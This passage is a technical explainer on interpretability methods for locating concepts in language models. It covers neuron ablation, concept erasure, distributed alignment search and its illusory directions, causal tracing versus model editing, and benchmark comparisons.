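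Clean neurons don't make facts easy to locate, however. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent related concepts. Other behaviours also depend on many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In a big model, the remaining 7.8% is still a large number of activations.

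inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active part of their model untouched, and that the share kept rises to about 18% once this part is included. These results are compatible with most neurons having one job. They do mean that ablating a single neuron will often have too small an effect to detect, especially in a large model.

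Neuron ablation works best on groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced subject–verb agreement to about 100 MLP neurons that together control the model's choice of verb form. A researcher can ablate such a group, compare the effect with that of ablating random groups from the same layers, and then use descriptions of the neurons to decide which concepts to erase.

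Shared directions also remain a problem for erasure despite the new evidence. Each layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Even if every neuron had only one function, erasing one direction from the stream could remove part of what other neurons wrote.

When a concept takes up several dimensions, a group of directions, or subspace, is a better unit than one direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into perpendicular subspaces without using labels, and shows how a badly chosen direction can mislead. Suppose the first entry of an activation varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0 but would change the output if it were anything else. Two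 inputs have the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If a researcher takes the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and gives the first input the second one's component along it, the result is

$$(1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The second entry is now −1, a value that never occurs normally, and the output changes. This makes the diagonal look important, although the network uses neither entry on normal inputs. LEACE avoids this error because it moves activations only along differences between class averages, and those averages never differ in the second entry. A direction found by searching for a large effect on the output can still lead to this error.

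Some concepts may also need a more specific label. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks often represent a value together with its role by combining a vector for each. A network that does this would use different vectors for the subject being plural and the nearest noun being plural. An eraser fitted with a label for whether the sentence contains a plural noun would mix the two. In the keys experiment, the label should be the subject's number, and the other noun's number should vary independently.

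### From coarse to fine

A search that starts with the smallest units has too many candidates and mostly tiny effects. Starting with large units and narrowing down avoids both problems:

1. **Choose the behaviour, measure and subgroups before looking inside the model.** Zhang and colleagues found that images helped most with extended and dusty galaxies before they examined any head. The large effect of Head 3 on dusty galaxies was therefore not the best result picked from many arbitrary subgroups.
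2. **Find the layers.** Skip or patch each layer, and score a short answer if possible, since long answers make almost every layer look important. A layer that passes on information from earlier ones can look unimportant at this step, so the result narrows the search without ruling anything out.
3. **Screen the components inside those layers.** Ablate the attention and MLP sub-layers separately, then the heads. If there are too many heads, a gradient-based estimate can choose which to ablate. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effects of all 144 heads in AION-1 with one backward pass per galaxy. In the first layer, where they also had real ablations, the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation of 0.958).
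4. **Confirm the best candidates on new inputs, singly and in groups.** The controls are random components from the same layers. For heads, the hook's position needs checking first. When Huang zeroed part of the attention module's output, after the model had already mixed the heads, the five highest-ranked heads had none in common with the correct five.
5. **Erase the candidate concepts.** Start with the whole layer's output, then erase each concept from the output of the components that passed step 4. The first edit tests whether the concept matters at that depth, and the second whether these components supply it.
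6. **Move to neurons, links or subspaces only if the claim requires it.** GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so at each step down more effects will look significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for 72 tests just to compare 12 heads on the full test set and five subgroups.

If the question starts from a concept, such as whether a model uses the fact that a subject is singular or plural, step 5 should come first, at several depths. Ablation then helps to find the components that supply the concept. If there are no labels, the search has to begin with ablation, and the inputs on which performance drops most can suggest which properties to label. Those properties are only candidates, as Head 3 showed. The search may also narrow the location only to a layer. In AION-1, every head in the first layer carried some of the information about spatial extent, so continuing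 to look for a single responsible head would have been a mistake.

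## Checking a location with other tests

Ablation and erasure both involve removing something from a network and checking whether its behaviour changes, but almost any damage to a network can change its behaviour. A claimed location is more convincing if it is also supported by test results that damage alone would rarely produce.

### Swapping a concept along a direction

Suppose a direction $v$, of length 1, seems to carry the number of "keys" after layer 12. Erasing it should make the model less sure of the verb, but replacing plural with singular should make it choose the wrong verb. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and records the activation $h_s$. The researcher then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and changes the activation $h_b$ to

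$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\,v.$$

This is the projection used for erasure, with $h_s$ in place of the mean $m$. The edited activation has the singular prompt's component along $v$ and matches the plural prompt in every other direction. If later layers read number from $v$, the model should now give "is" a higher probability than "are", and the reverse swap should have the opposite effect. General damage can narrow the gap between the two probabilities but is unlikely to change which verb is more probable in both swaps.

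The difference between the class averages is one choice for $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns the direction from its effect on the output. It starts from a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of prompts, and compares each output with the answer the model should give if the concept had changed. It then adjusts $v$ by gradient descent to bring the two closer, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the output, it can find one that the network does not normally use.

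### A direction through unused neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only neuron 3 carries the signal from the input to the output. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

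A swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ leaves neuron 3 unchanged. With an input of 1 and a source input of 3, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. The swap adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the first, giving $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3. This happens because the disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron.

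The diagonal direction in the previous section is misleading in the same way. The network there also has a real route through neuron 3, and swapping neuron 3 gives the same output as swapping along $v$, so the output alone can't show which of the two the network uses. A full swap of neurons 1 and 2 reveals the problem, because it gives $(3, 0, 1)$ and the output is still 1.

MLP sub-layers can contain many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for illusory directions in these activations using the indirect object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. Swapping the signal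 should therefore make the model choose the repeated name.

They ran DAS at two sites between these groups of heads. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the correct and repeated names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the repeated name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
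| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the rest of it | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, later computation reads only what remains after removing everything that the output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, every direction can be read by some later head, so the researchers counted only what the queries of three name mover heads read.

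The MLP direction fails two checks. Removing the part that can't reach the output eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly improves the model's performance instead of worsening it. A third check compares how well each part of the direction separates the two kinds of prompt. In the MLP, the part that can't reach the output separated them much more clearly than the part that can, as in the three-neuron network.

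The residual-stream direction passes. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream because everything that earlier components write at a token position passes through it, while a signal can bypass an MLP.

Researchers disagree about whether the MLP result is an illusion. In the three-neuron network, one could say that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ both carry the signal and that their effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in a real model. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and they expect nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components to contain such a direction.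 They acknowledge that their argument assumes heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, quote them as preferring to read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The two sides are partly answering different questions. Intervening on the direction changes the model's output through this MLP, which may be worth knowing. But a claim about location is about where the model uses the information on ordinary inputs, and the −8% from swapping the whole MLP counts against locating it there.

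### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even the residual-stream direction that passed the checks had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this larger effect doesn't imply that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly than the full activation does.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that curvature is ignored, swapping the whole activation changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$. Swapping along a direction $d$ adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, which changes the score by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, these effects add up to that of the whole:

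$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together push the output back.

For example, take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Swapping the whole activation changes the score by 1, and so does swapping along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the inputs differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, and swapping along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the activation 0.35 along the second entry, where the two inputs don't differ. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still changes the score by 0.5. The halfway direction combines disconnected and dormant parts, as in the three-neuron network.

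When all pairs of prompts share one direction that the output reads, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. In tasks with two fixed answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the end of the network, which allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole.

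They first tested DAS on the last layer's output at the final token. The prediction depends only on this activation, so swapping all of it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input. Across 14 models, DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the source prompt. When they instead trained from the same starting directions to match the effect of the whole swap, the result typically differed from it by only 3%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

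In six smaller models, swapping the subspace found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, swapping the subspace changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was swapped too. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the whole input.

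In some cases, however, swapping the learned direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation. In a film review containing the verb "cherished", swapping the whole activation at that word after layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of swapping the whole input, while swapping only the learned direction had 86%. Freezing all later attention weights at their unedited values reduced the 86% to 9%, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

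CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 tasks, ranks methods for finding directions by the size of their effects. DAS scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, but it is trained to maximise this effect, so its lead is not by itself evidence that it finds a better location. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had mixed up two sets of token positions, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected it, probes and differences between class averages came close to the whole-activation score on those tasks, and DAS remained above it.

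They recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its uncertainty.
2. Report the learned direction's effect as a multiple of that effect. Any excess over 1 is not further evidence about the site.
3. If swapping the whole activation has no clear effect, don't treat the learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

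They also advise repeating the swap with attention frozen. The whole procedure takes at most five edited forward passes per pair of prompts. It measures effects in log odds, because accuracy can't show an excess once every answer has changed. The comparison can miss a site whose information matters only in combination with several others, so a failure at step 3 leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't disprove it.

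Directions that are not fitted to the output are less prone to this problem. In the six models, excluding the indirect object task, swapping activations only along the difference between class averages had 0.88 times the total effect of swapping whole activations. That direction is a sensible place to start for a researcher who has just fitted an eraser.

Different interventions on the same activation can lead to different conclusions. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, along with versions of the same questions that reversed cause and effect. They found the main direction along which the model's activations differed between the two versions.

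- Erasing this direction at layer 27 reduced the KL divergence between the answers to the two versions by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction barely changed it.
- Pushing activations along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points on questions whose prompts contradicted common sense.
- Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched commonsense question raised accuracy from 0 to 57.1% on 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly.

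Erasure has a large effect partly because Ding and Zhang chose the direction along which the paired activations differed most. The result of replacing the whole activation is also easy to overinterpret, because layer 27 is at the end of a 28-layer model and the inserted activation may already contain the other question's finished answer. Together, the results suggest that the direction helps the model tell the two versions apart, but they give no evidence that it controls the answer by itself.

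### Predicting which layer to edit

A correct location should also help predict something the original experiment did not measure. Editing facts seems an obvious test, because if one layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this for causal tracing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

Causal tracing is the experiment described earlier that adds noise to a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and then restores clean activations. The tracing effect of a layer is

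$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{noise, layer restored}) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Hase and colleagues computed it by restoring five MLP layers at a time, for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model state a falsehood, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. ROME makes a rank-one change to the output weight matrix of one MLP sub-layer. They measured success by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

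ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects are largest in early layers on average, though for many individual facts they peak in layers 1–3 or 16–20. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), whereas it should be positive if tracing showed where to edit. Across layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

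ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. This is one reason for caution, because it leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The gain was largest on a task built to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject.

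These results undermine using tracing to choose which layer to edit. They also undermine the reverse inference, that a layer stores a fact because an edit there changed it. When edits work in nearly every layer, a successful edit in one layer is little evidence that the fact is stored there.

The results leave open whether tracing correctly identifies where activations carry a fact during a forward pass. As Hase and colleagues point out, that is a different question from where a change in the weights can override the fact. Tracing itself could be part of the problem, because noise can produce a peak that disappears when the researcher swaps in another subject instead. However, ablating activations with zeros predicted editing success no better. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two models, the larger of which was GPT-J.

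Makelov and colleagues suggest why edits work in so many layers. They show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations, and the two had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of the direction that the original output matrix maps to zero, the success score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route through an MLP that plays no part in recalling the fact. This explains how edits can succeed in the wrong layers, but it doesn't identify the layers involved in recall.

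Predictions about the unedited model avoid this problem. For example, if a head carries the subject's number to the verb, the model should make more mistakes on sentences where that head attends to "cabinet" instead of "keys". A researcher can check this on new sentences without intervening.

### Comparing with known effects

None of these tests shows how large a concept's effect should be. A benchmark can, if its designers control how the texts are generated. In *LIBERTy*, a program draws the values of concepts, such as a patient's symptoms, from an explicit causal model, and GPT-4o writes a text from them. To change one concept, the program keeps all the random factors fixed and updates any concepts that depend on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same outline and background details. The reference effect is the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts.

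The benchmark scores each method's estimates on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is how far the estimates are from the reference effects, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is how often the method correctly judges which of two changes has the larger effect on a prediction, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

The LEACE estimate of a symptom's effect is the change in prediction after erasing the symptom from the model's internal representation of the text. These estimates had an error distance of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. The best method, which looks for similar texts where the concept has the other value, scored 0.36 and 0.75. The figures are not exactly comparable, because they average three models for LEACE and five for the other method, but LEACE's ordering was no better than guessing. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by their overall importance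 to one of the models, where two of its top three were correct.

Part of LEACE's error comes from comparing two different changes. The reference effect is the effect of switching a symptom between present and absent, whereas LEACE moves the average activations for patients with and without the symptom to a shared average. If 30% of patients report dizziness, erasing it moves their average activation only 70% of the way to the average for the other patients. It also moves the other patients' average 30% of the way towards the average for those with dizziness. The change in a model's prediction after erasure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of removing the symptom from the text, even when "absent" has a clear meaning.

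For many concepts, erasure has no matching reference effect. Another dataset in the benchmark contains interviews with nurses who work in family practice, intensive care, psychiatry or emergency medicine. An intensive care nurse's department could be changed to any of the other three, and each change has its own reference effect. Erasure produces a single edited activation that doesn't correspond to any department, so it can't be matched to one of these effects.

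Erasing the department can still test whether a model uses it, as with grammatical number earlier. But a swap is better for estimating the effect of moving a nurse from intensive care to emergency medicine. The researcher would replace the activation's components along the directions that separate the departments with their values from an emergency nurse's interview. Each possible change of department would then have its own edited activation, and the researcher could compare its effect with the matching reference effect.
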